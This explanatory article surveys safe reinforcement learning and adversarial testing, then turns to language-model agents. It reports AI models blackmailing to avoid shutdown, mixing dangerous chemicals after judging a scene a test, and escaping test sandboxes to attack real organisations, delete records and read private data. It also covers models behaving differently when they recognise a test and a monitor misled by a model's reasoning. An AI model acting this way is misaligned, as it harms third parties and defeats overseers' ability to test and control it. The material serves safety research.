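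6. It updates the value estimates and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps, then returns to step 2.

An imagined fall counts as much as a real one, so the delivery robot could learn from thousands of them after each real trip.

Each imagined sequence starts from a state the agent has visited and lasts only ten steps, which limits how much the model's errors can grow. Thomas and colleagues also tried five steps, which worked slightly less well. The sequence should be longer than the delay between a fatal mistake and the accident, but predictions further ahead are less reliable, so a robot that needs 50 steps to stop would need a much better model than one that needs five.

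They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A violation was a fall or, for the cheetah, its head touching the ground. SMBPO earned at least as much reward as four model-free safety methods, with what they describe as "a fraction of the violations" during training. The same algorithm without a penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the world model alone doesn't account for the improvement. Raising the penalty reduced violations more but slowed progress on the task.

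Zhang and Guo (2022) later repeated the comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* and confirmed that SMBPO earned high rewards with few violations on all four robots. Two ordinary model-free methods earned much less, even after many violations. But Zhang and Guo's own model-free method did about as well as SMBPO. It trains a classifier on the agent's failures and applies a penalty whenever the classifier predicts danger. An agent can therefore learn more from each failure without a world model.

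*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) compares SMBPO with Recovery RL, the method with a separate recovery policy. Recovery RL first learns from recorded demonstrations. Each method's score is its average reward per step divided by its total number of violations, so higher is better.

| Robot | SMBPO | Recovery RL with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 28.68 | 13.12 |
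| Cheetah | 147.00 | 146.30 |
| Hopper | 5.74 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid | 0.69 | 0.71 |

SMBPO had a clear lead only on the ant, which it didn't learn to control well, so it may have avoided falls there partly by doing little. Although these results are averages over just three runs, they suggest that data collected in advance can make up for much of what a model-free method lacks.

### Why the agent still has real accidents

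SMBPO's agent takes its first steps at random, before it has a model to predict catastrophes. Once it has a model, the predictions are least reliable in places the agent has not been. Suppose the delivery robot has driven only on flat floors. Its model has learned that driving forward keeps the robot at the same height, so it may predict that the robot will move straight out over the stairs and reach the other side. Because the model predicts no fall, the penalty never applies.

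A hand-built simulator that includes the staircase doesn't make this mistake, because engineers have programmed gravity into it. A learned model can contain only the physics that can be learned from its data. Using several networks helps if their predictions about the stairs differ. But networks that have all trained on flat floors can easily make the same wrong prediction.

Training can also drive the agent towards the model's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *model exploitation*. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can take a corner near the stairs at full speed, the robot learns to prefer that route because it looks faster than any safe one.

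The proof by Thomas and colleagues relies on a worst-case rule that guards against this. In their experiments, they averaged over the networks instead, so the proof doesn't cover those results. Averaging worked better, probably because the worst-case rule made the agent too cautious to explore.

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) takes a middle way between the average and the worst case. It requires an action to look safe even under a fairly unfavourable prediction, such as one two standard deviations worse than the average. If the model predicts that the robot will stop 20 cm from the edge, with a standard deviation of 15 cm, the rule rejects the action because a stop two standard deviations further on would be 10 cm past the edge. But if the model is confidently wrong, its standard deviation will be too small and the rule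 will offer little protection.

Prior knowledge of the physics helps more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024), adding an inaccurate prior model to the learned networks cut violations roughly tenfold without lowering the reward. Even a crude model of gravity would predict the fall that the delivery robot can't learn about from its flat-floor data.

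Newer methods have reduced accidents further. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports nearly zero violations across a range of control tasks. *CAPSULE* (2026), which trains its model on recorded data before the agent starts to explore, had the fewest violations of the methods compared on the hopper. Nearly zero violations is an excellent result only when an occasional failure, such as a robot falling over, is acceptable.

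A model could also learn from accidents that happened to others. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes that agents practise mainly in general world models trained on large collections of real-world data. They would enter the real world only occasionally, for tests and to collect data that improve the model. If those collections included other robots falling down other staircases, the delivery robot might not need to fall itself, provided the model recognised its staircase as similar.

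### People who react to the agent

Gravity stays the same when a robot changes its policy, but people's behavior can change. Suppose everyone in a simulated office steps aside when the delivery robot approaches. The robot isn't penalized for driving straight at them, so it learns to do that. In the real office, someone wearing headphones may not move, and the robot could hit them.

The methods that handle uncertain friction don't automatically help here. Engineers could randomise how fast the simulated people walk, but if those people step aside in every version, the cost is low in all of them, and so the pessimistic cost stays low. To fix this, the engineers would have to think of including people who freeze or step the wrong way.

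Recording real people doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people respond to how the robot behaves. If a new policy makes the robot always brake for pedestrians, the office staff may learn to walk right in front of it. They would then come closer than anyone did in recordings made under the old policy, perhaps too close for the robot to stop.

This matters most in driving, where nearly every manoeuvre depends on other people. As and colleagues showed with a real race car that avoidance can survive a change in physics, but the car had a fixed goal and fixed obstacles, so their tests didn't show how avoidance fares in traffic. Avoidance may also fail on new roads within a simulator. The penalised agent that Li, Peng and Zhou tested had learned from thousands of simulated collisions and still crashed often on simulated roads it hadn't seen.

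The production-car model of Ren and colleagues is better evidence because it learned from encounters with real road users. But its improvement appeared in reconstructed traffic scenes, where the recorded drivers were reacting to the original car. If the improved car brakes half a second earlier, the recording doesn't show whether the driver behind would have braked in time, so the simulation relies on an assumption about that driver's response.

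## Searching for failures with an adversary

Even in an accurate simulator, an agent may never meet the catastrophe it should avoid. Suppose a pipe above the landing leaks on 1 in 100,000 of the delivery robot's trips, and the robot falls down the stairs on half of those trips. If the simulated pipe leaks equally rarely, there is a 90% chance that the robot makes 10,000 simulated trips without a leak and learns nothing about the danger. If engineers know about the pipe, they can make it leak more often in the simulator. If they don't know what could go wrong, they can use an *adversary*, a person or program that looks for situations in which the agent fails.

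### Making a rare event common

If the simulated pipe leaks on 1 trip in 10, then 10,000 trips contain about 1,000 leaks and 500 falls. The raw fall rate is 5%, which is far too high. Importance sampling, which can also estimate a new policy's return from old records, corrects the rate by giving each trip the weight p/q. Here p is the real probability of the trip's conditions and q is their probability in the simulator:

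- With a leak, the weight is 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001.
- Without a leak, it is 0.99999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11.

The estimated fall rate is 500 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or five in a million, which is correct. Its standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 105 million trips to be as precise.

The weights can't correct for conditions that the simulator never produces, and conditions that it produces too rarely are also a problem. If a loose cable trips the robot on 1 in 1,000 real trips but only 1 in 100,000 simulated ones, each simulated fall of this kind has a weight of 100. Most sets of 10,000 simulated trips would include no such fall, and a single one would raise the estimated rate by one percentage point.

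The engineer can also use these weights in training. A fall after a leak then counts as a penalty of 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005, so the average penalty per trip is 0.00025, as in the real building. If the robot can't see the water, it will still cross the landing, because the shorter route is worth 0.12 more. Correct weights preserve the trade-off between reward and risk that the engineer chose. If a fall must never happen, the engineer can leave the weights out and train the robot as if the pipe really leaked on every tenth trip. The average penalty is then 2.5, and the robot learns to take the back corridor.

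### Letting the algorithm choose what to oversample

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies events that happen whatever the agent does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. It assumes that engineers know the event's true probability and can change how often the event happens in the simulator. The paper's algorithm starts by making the event happen half the time, then adjusts the rate to match the event's share of the value estimate.

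For example, normal operation might contribute 0.6 to the value of a state, while an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 carries a penalty of 50. The event's contribution has a magnitude of 0.0005, so the algorithm ends up simulating the event at a rate of about 1 in 1,200. With a penalty of 50,000, the rate would be about 45%. A larger penalty produces more examples here, but only because someone has already identified the event and built it into the simulator. Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates for a fixed policy eventually become correct.

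Ciosek and Whiteson's *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events* (2016) requires engineers to list the conditions that the simulator can vary, such as wind or friction, but not to know which events are dangerous. The algorithm, OFFER, alternates between improving the policy with a weighted policy gradient and changing how often each condition occurs so that the gradient estimates vary less. Crashes cause much of that variation, so OFFER learns to sample the conditions that lead to them more often. It did substantially better than an ordinary policy gradient on variants of Mountain Car and on a simulated robot arm. But it learns which conditions matter from the runs it has sampled, so it has to come across a crash by chance before it can look for more.

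### Traffic that provokes crashes

Drivers in the United States crash about twice per million miles. Showing that a self-driving car is equally safe would take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced the mileage needed in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by training the simulated vehicles around the car to provoke crashes.

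The weight of a test is now a product with a factor for each action the other vehicles take, so a few tests with huge weights could dominate the estimate, as with long runs in old records. In Feng and colleagues' system, the other vehicles drive as people normally do except at selected moments, when one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre. Outside those moments, every factor is 1 and leaves the weight unchanged.

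The adversary has the same difficulty as the delivery robot, because it learns from crashes and crashes are rare. Feng and colleagues therefore edit its training data, deleting every moment without a near-term risk of a crash and joining up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the steps. An adversary trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on the full set did not.

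In simulated drives of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from about 1 in 6.3 million to 1 in 312. After reweighting, the estimated rate matched the one in normal traffic. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles. The estimates are correct only if the model of normal traffic is accurate, since that model supplies p.

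### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

An adversary can also learn from an agent's failures earlier in training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting situation. After 300,000 training episodes, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid, fell only once in 110,000 episodes. That was too few failures to learn from, so they trained the network on failures from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often.

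To find a failure, their method samples many starting situations and runs the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it samples risky situations more often and reweights the results. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, taken over five agents, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

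| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median saving in finding a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The savings in estimating the failure rate were smaller, at 14-fold and 34-fold, because a good estimate has to cover every common type of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

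Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting agents from the situations in which they had failed during training. This was often an efficient way to find failures, but one humanoid agent passed all of these tests and still had other failures. It had learned to handle those particular situations but still had the underlying weakness.

The predictor works only if weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That was true of falls and collisions in these simulations. But a skilled agent may find new ways to fail, as the Road Runner agent did when it got past the Blocker.

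### Training a filter against human attackers

*Adversarial training* uses an adversary to find failures, adds them to the training data, and repeats the search. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested it on a language model that added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. A classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character, and the researchers treated each injury it missed as a catastrophe.

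They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier failed to detect. In the second, another language model paraphrased the successful attacks. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

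The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 ordinary examples, the same number as the original classifier. Both were reliable because they used a very strict threshold, rejecting anything with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%, including a quarter of the harmless examples. Rejecting that many was acceptable because the language model could write another sentence. At 2 misses per 100,000 examples, either classifier would miss about 2,000 injuries in 100 million examples.

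Adversarial training slowed attacks. The average time to find a missed injury rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The injuries that contractors got past the final classifier also tended to be milder or only implied. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more serious failures with direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. So the contractors' difficulty in finding serious failures was poor evidence that none were left.

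### Recent results in driving

In 2026, the clearest gains came from training self-driving systems on generated scenes of dangerous traffic. An adversary that only tries to cause crashes may produce scenes in which no driver could avoid one, and a system learns little from these. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) therefore generates scenes that are dangerous but solvable, and selects them to suit the system's current ability. Compared with training on recorded traffic alone, this method lowered the crash rate from 18.65% to 11.80% in normal simulated traffic and from 40.31% to 31.37% in adversarial traffic. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2026) report that training on crashes and near misses together improved safety by up to 90%.

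Aiming the scenes at the weaknesses of a particular driving system also helps. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared such scenes with equally adversarial ones not aimed at any system. The table gives collision rates in a simulator where the car's decisions change what happens next.

| Driving system | No added scenes | Untargeted scenes | Targeted scenes |
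|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 28.0% | 19.1% | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 38.8% | 19.2% |

In these results, the targeted scenes roughly halved collisions for both systems, while the untargeted ones helped only SparseDrive. The untargeted scenes did help DiffusionDrive in replays of recorded attacks, so testing only on replays would have overstated their benefit.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) also found large differences between systems. Training on its generated scenes, together with a larger set of possible manoeuvres, cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%. The larger set alone raised the rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the scenes. The rate for another system, UniAD, fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. These rates are much higher than in ordinary driving because the tests were deliberately dangerous, but they show that adversarial training can remove many failures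 and still leave many others.

### Why a clean search is weak evidence

An adversary can find only failures that it can construct and that a judge can recognise. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that an agent has a catastrophic flaw and that, if it does, there is a 50% chance their adversary can construct a situation that reveals it. They search until the adversary would have found any flaw it could reveal, and it finds none. The chance of a flaw has fallen only from 50% to about 33%, and searching longer with the same adversary will not lower it further.

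The judge matters as much as the adversary. Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can recognise a catastrophe in any example they see during training, and they chose injuries partly because non-experts can spot them. If an adversary gets a coding agent to write a script with a hidden security hole, and the judge misses the hole and labels the script safe, training may make such scripts more likely.

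After engineers train an agent on the failures an adversary finds, a later search by that adversary that finds none is weaker evidence of safety, because the agent may have learned only to resist that adversary's methods. A second adversary that works differently is a better test, provided the engineers keep the failures it finds out of training.

Ordinary testing can miss rare failures. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that develops an idea of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, considers an agent that has passed N random tests. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next M uses is M/(N + M + 1). After a million clean tests, that chance is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. The calculation also assumes that real use looks exactly like the tests.

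An agent that could tell a test from real use might behave well in every test. In the post's example, an agent does harm only if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when the post appeared. The agent could check the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to factor the number to build the input.

### Penalising failures that nobody can stage

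Christiano's proposal, *relaxed adversarial training*, asks the adversary only to *describe* such an input, for example as "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

P(real use includes such an input) × P(the agent does harm, given such an input).

If these are 1% and 90%, the product is 0.9%. With a penalty of 50 for the harm, training would subtract 0.45 from the agent's reward, even though nobody has seen the harm or can produce the input that causes it.

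Some descriptions are unfair because they already assume the failure. For example, no agent could pass a test on "an input that makes the agent do harm". Christiano's version excludes such descriptions. The post instead relies on the first probability to give them little weight if they are unlikely to come true.

The second probability is much harder to estimate. The overseer can't run the agent on the input, so it has to infer what the agent would do from the agent's internal computations. In the proposal, the overseer is a strengthened version of the agent, with help from people, so it might share the agent's flaw. The post suggests using an older version that people already trust, but this works only while the older version can understand the newer one.

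According to a comment on Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), the lack of a practical way to implement the relaxed approach is a roadblock. Jermyn's alternative lets the adversary change the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The adversary looks for a limited change that makes the output harmful, and training teaches the network to give a safe output anyway. A hidden trigger also works by changing these activations, so the adversary may be able to reproduce its effect without knowing the trigger.

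*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) found that latent adversarial training can make image and language models more robust to failures even when developers had no examples that triggered them. It also found that methods meant to increase robustness sometimes made models less robust to new failures. A later version, described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), targets particular harmful behaviours, so developers have to know what those behaviours are.

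The size of the permitted change is hard to choose. The adversary may never reproduce the trigger's effect if the change is too small, but if it is too large, the adversary can make any network misbehave, including one that would be safe on every real input. The method also gives no estimate of the remaining risk. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate the probability of very rare outputs, importance sampling and extrapolation from a model's activations. Its tests cover only outputs of a single token, a short piece of text, whereas a coding agent may write thousands of tokens before it deletes a database.

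## Simulated dilemmas for language-model agents

A coding agent built on a language model can learn without an adversary that deleting a company's only database is a disaster, because its training text contains many accounts of such losses. It can usually explain why a careful engineer makes a backup first. But explaining a danger is easier than avoiding it, so developers also write fictional situations in which an agent could do serious harm, let a model act in them, and train it on the better choices. The model can make as many mistakes as the training requires without destroying any real data.

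### Acting in spite of a known danger

In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six recent models ordinary instructions in eleven scenes, each containing a hazard. In one scene, the model controlled a simulated robot arm and had to prepare a solution from a bottle of bleach and a bottle of hydrochloric acid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the mixture would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour anyway and mention the gas in its report afterwards.

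In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted. A robot that learns from imagined falls needs a world model and a description of the unsafe states. These models had the equivalent of both, but their policies still favored following the instruction over avoiding the danger. Part of the cause may be a tendency to finish the task. When there was a safe way to complete it, the share of unsafe episodes under step-by-step control fell from 40% to 25%.

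### Examples, reasons and stories

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut the agent down and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would remove such behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models. In three tests, the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it chose the harmful action 22% of the time on average. Most of its safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that where this training didn't apply, the model acted like the AIs portrayed in its original training text, which includes a good deal of science fiction. Consistent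 with this, in one test it chose the harmful action more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The table compares several kinds of training data.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with answers that avoid the harm | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with answers that also give reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
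| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the tests, yet the rate fell only to 15%. To get better examples, the researchers gave extra instructions to the model that wrote them, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers avoided the same harms but more often explained why, and the rate fell to about 3%.

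The advice in the last row resembles the tests least, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. The quality of the explanations again mattered most. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its models should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

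Training a model on scenarios too similar to a test can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than later models that had never trained on them. On the blackmail test alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the later models would have looked about equally safe.

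Stories helped too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (It started higher because this model had had little other training.)

Most of these experiments used imitation without penalties, because imitation is quicker to run than reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning. Both methods give the model examples without a real victim. The results also suggest that a model learns more from an example when it comes with a good explanation, which a penalty alone doesn't provide.

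### How long the training lasts

Later training could erase these lessons, just as game-playing agents forgot their penalties. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning, and the benefits of the documents survived. But that training also targeted harmless behaviour, so it gave the models little incentive to unlearn it.

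Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, ran a harder test, in which the later training rewarded only helpfulness. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. If the agent sends an email or changes a medical record, the second model makes up a plausible result, and no real email or record is involved. A third model scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

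Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that are easy to carry out badly. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't say how large. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's existing order. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

Plaut trained four small open models with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). This method takes two recorded attempts at the same task and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. He trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. To find out how much safety survived, he compared three versions of each model:

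persistence = (safety after both trainings − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

Suppose a model scores 1.4 after helpfulness training only, 2.4 after safety training only, and 2.24 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence is then (2.24 − 1.4) / (2.4 − 1.4), or 84%, which was the average across the four models. When the order was reversed, almost none of the gain in helpfulness remained.

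Plaut suggests that working cautiously may also be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so further training would change it little. But he hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was simply weak. Across all the training schemes, the models that gained most in safety lost most in helpfulness, so some of their safety probably came from doing less. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did well on both, scoring 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness on the same tasks, but none of Plaut's models learned to do so.

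### Unfamiliar tools and settings

Plaut tested his models on new tasks from the same collection. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested an agent in a different line of work from the one it was trained in. Their agent first learned to be an office assistant with 18 tools, such as a calendar and a mailbox. Each tool has a label, hidden from the agent, that records whether its effects are reversible, so a program can count every irreversible action the agent takes without the user's consent.

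Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without consent in 498 office tasks. After training on correct examples, it took none and completed nearly every task. The next test was an online shop with tools the model had never used. The untrained model took 7 irreversible actions without consent in 547 shop tasks, while the trained versions took 24 and 37. Depending on the version, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved a purchase. Training had apparently tied the habit of asking to the names of the office tools.

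Kovalenko and Redchych then continued the training with wrong actions as well as correct ones. This resembles a penalty because it lowers the probability of each wrong action at the point where the agent might take it. They compared three algorithms with a control that trained for just as long on correct examples only. The table gives the results in the shop.

| Training | Tasks completed | Irreversible actions without consent |
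|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Correct examples only (control) | 84% | 24 |
| With wrong actions, unlikelihood training | 63% | 16 |
| With wrong actions, negative preference optimisation | 71% | 16 |
| With wrong actions, DPO | 67% | 5 |

The researchers conclude that the wrong examples added nothing, because none of the three algorithms beat the control on unfamiliar tasks. The result for safety alone is more mixed, since DPO reduced irreversible actions from 24 to 5 but left many more tasks unfinished.

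The wrong examples also discouraged harmless actions that resembled them. Some taught the agent not to issue a series of single commands where one combined command would do. After unlikelihood training, its success at putting several items in a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. Showing the agent the labels and varying the tools' names reduced the irreversible actions only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The leading models are much larger than Qwen3-4B, so they may well generalise better.

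The setting can affect how safely a model acts even when the danger stays the same. Alt presented each hazard in six ways, from a chat about an imaginary robot to direct control of a simulated arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 2% of the chats and 80% of the simulator runs. The other two open models also became much less safe, but the three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase in unsafe actions. Alt suggests that their developers' safety training may have covered more kinds of agent work. The two OpenAI models acted unsafely in at most 10% of episodes in any setting, but some of this was due to excessive caution, since they also left 20% and 28% of the harmless control tasks unfinished when they controlled the robot step by step.

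### Telling a test from real use

All these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test or simulation. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*.

To measure how easily a model can recognise a test, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). The model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of traditional test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

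If a coding agent could tell tests from real use as well as GPT-5.2 did, and deleted databases only when it thought the situation was real, it would delete them in about 95% of real cases and at most 1.1% of tests. However, GPT-5.2 had been asked to make this distinction. When it was simply doing a task, its reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of safety tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. These figures may understate how often it suspected a test, because a model doesn't write down everything that affects its answer.

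To make tests harder to recognise, Williams and colleagues take a real conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. On three measures of evaluation awareness, rates in these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of rates in real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. The researchers gave the model that simulated the tools the original record, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model tried to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judging model chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

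Simulating conversations makes common misbehaviour easier to forecast, though one forecast was 21 times too low. It helps much less with catastrophes, because a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Forecasting from near misses might help with failures this rare, but not with dangers that arise only when a model gets abilities or tools that the old conversations don't cover.

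Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. In Alt's experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open models showed the same pattern. But models suspected a test more often when they gave a single answer than when they controlled a robot step by step. Single answers were also safer in general, so the type of task may explain part of the gap.

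Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one episode, DeepSeek's reasoning identified the scene as a simulated test that "probably wants the pour done", and the model then mixed the chemicals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw a related problem in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it could attack targets outside the permitted area. The model often reasoned about whether its environment was real, and sometimes justified an attack by saying the environment was simulated.

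Souly and colleagues doubt that this excuses the behaviour. The model also attacked when it was very unsure whether the target was real, and within a single run it could describe the same target as real at one point and simulated at another. Some of its evidence was wrong, such as when it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted only 63 characters. The stated belief may therefore have been a justification for the attack rather than its cause. The attacks also broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

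### Four tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

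In all four cases, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment, built by an outside company, connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Through one of them, it got into a security company's database.
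- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into one outside system but stopped when it realised that its target was real. In most reruns from earlier points, it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the environment didn't let it. It then entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

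Anthropic first described the three cases it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September, it said it had relied too much on the models' own statements. It now diagnosed *biased reasoning*, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

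The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic also reran the exercise from various points with stronger clues that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

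Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised the company was real but assumed it had permission to access the company's systems. In reruns, it continued to engage with them 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. A penalty for attacking real companies would probably not have corrected this mistake, because the model needed to learn to check whether it had permission.

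Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training but found two likely contributors. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings weren't real. It was right about those surroundings, but the habit is dangerous when a model mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

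The other likely contributor is training tasks that reward cheating or that no one can complete honestly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 such flawed environments. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did so. Bad habits from simulated tasks can evidently spread to quite different situations too.

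Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of any of this. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably also have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because that reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

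### Better behaviour or better recognition

Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic staged similar situations. In one exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted area. In another set of tasks, the model could finish only by leaving its isolated environment, or sandbox.

| Model | Runs with severe harm in the exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
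| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Broader training is one possible explanation. Anthropic had built a few environments in which an ordinary task becomes impossible for a legitimate reason and the model is rewarded only for stopping. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. When it retrained the model from a midpoint with a larger set of these environments, the average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The test scenarios were not part of the training, so the effect extended beyond the training examples.

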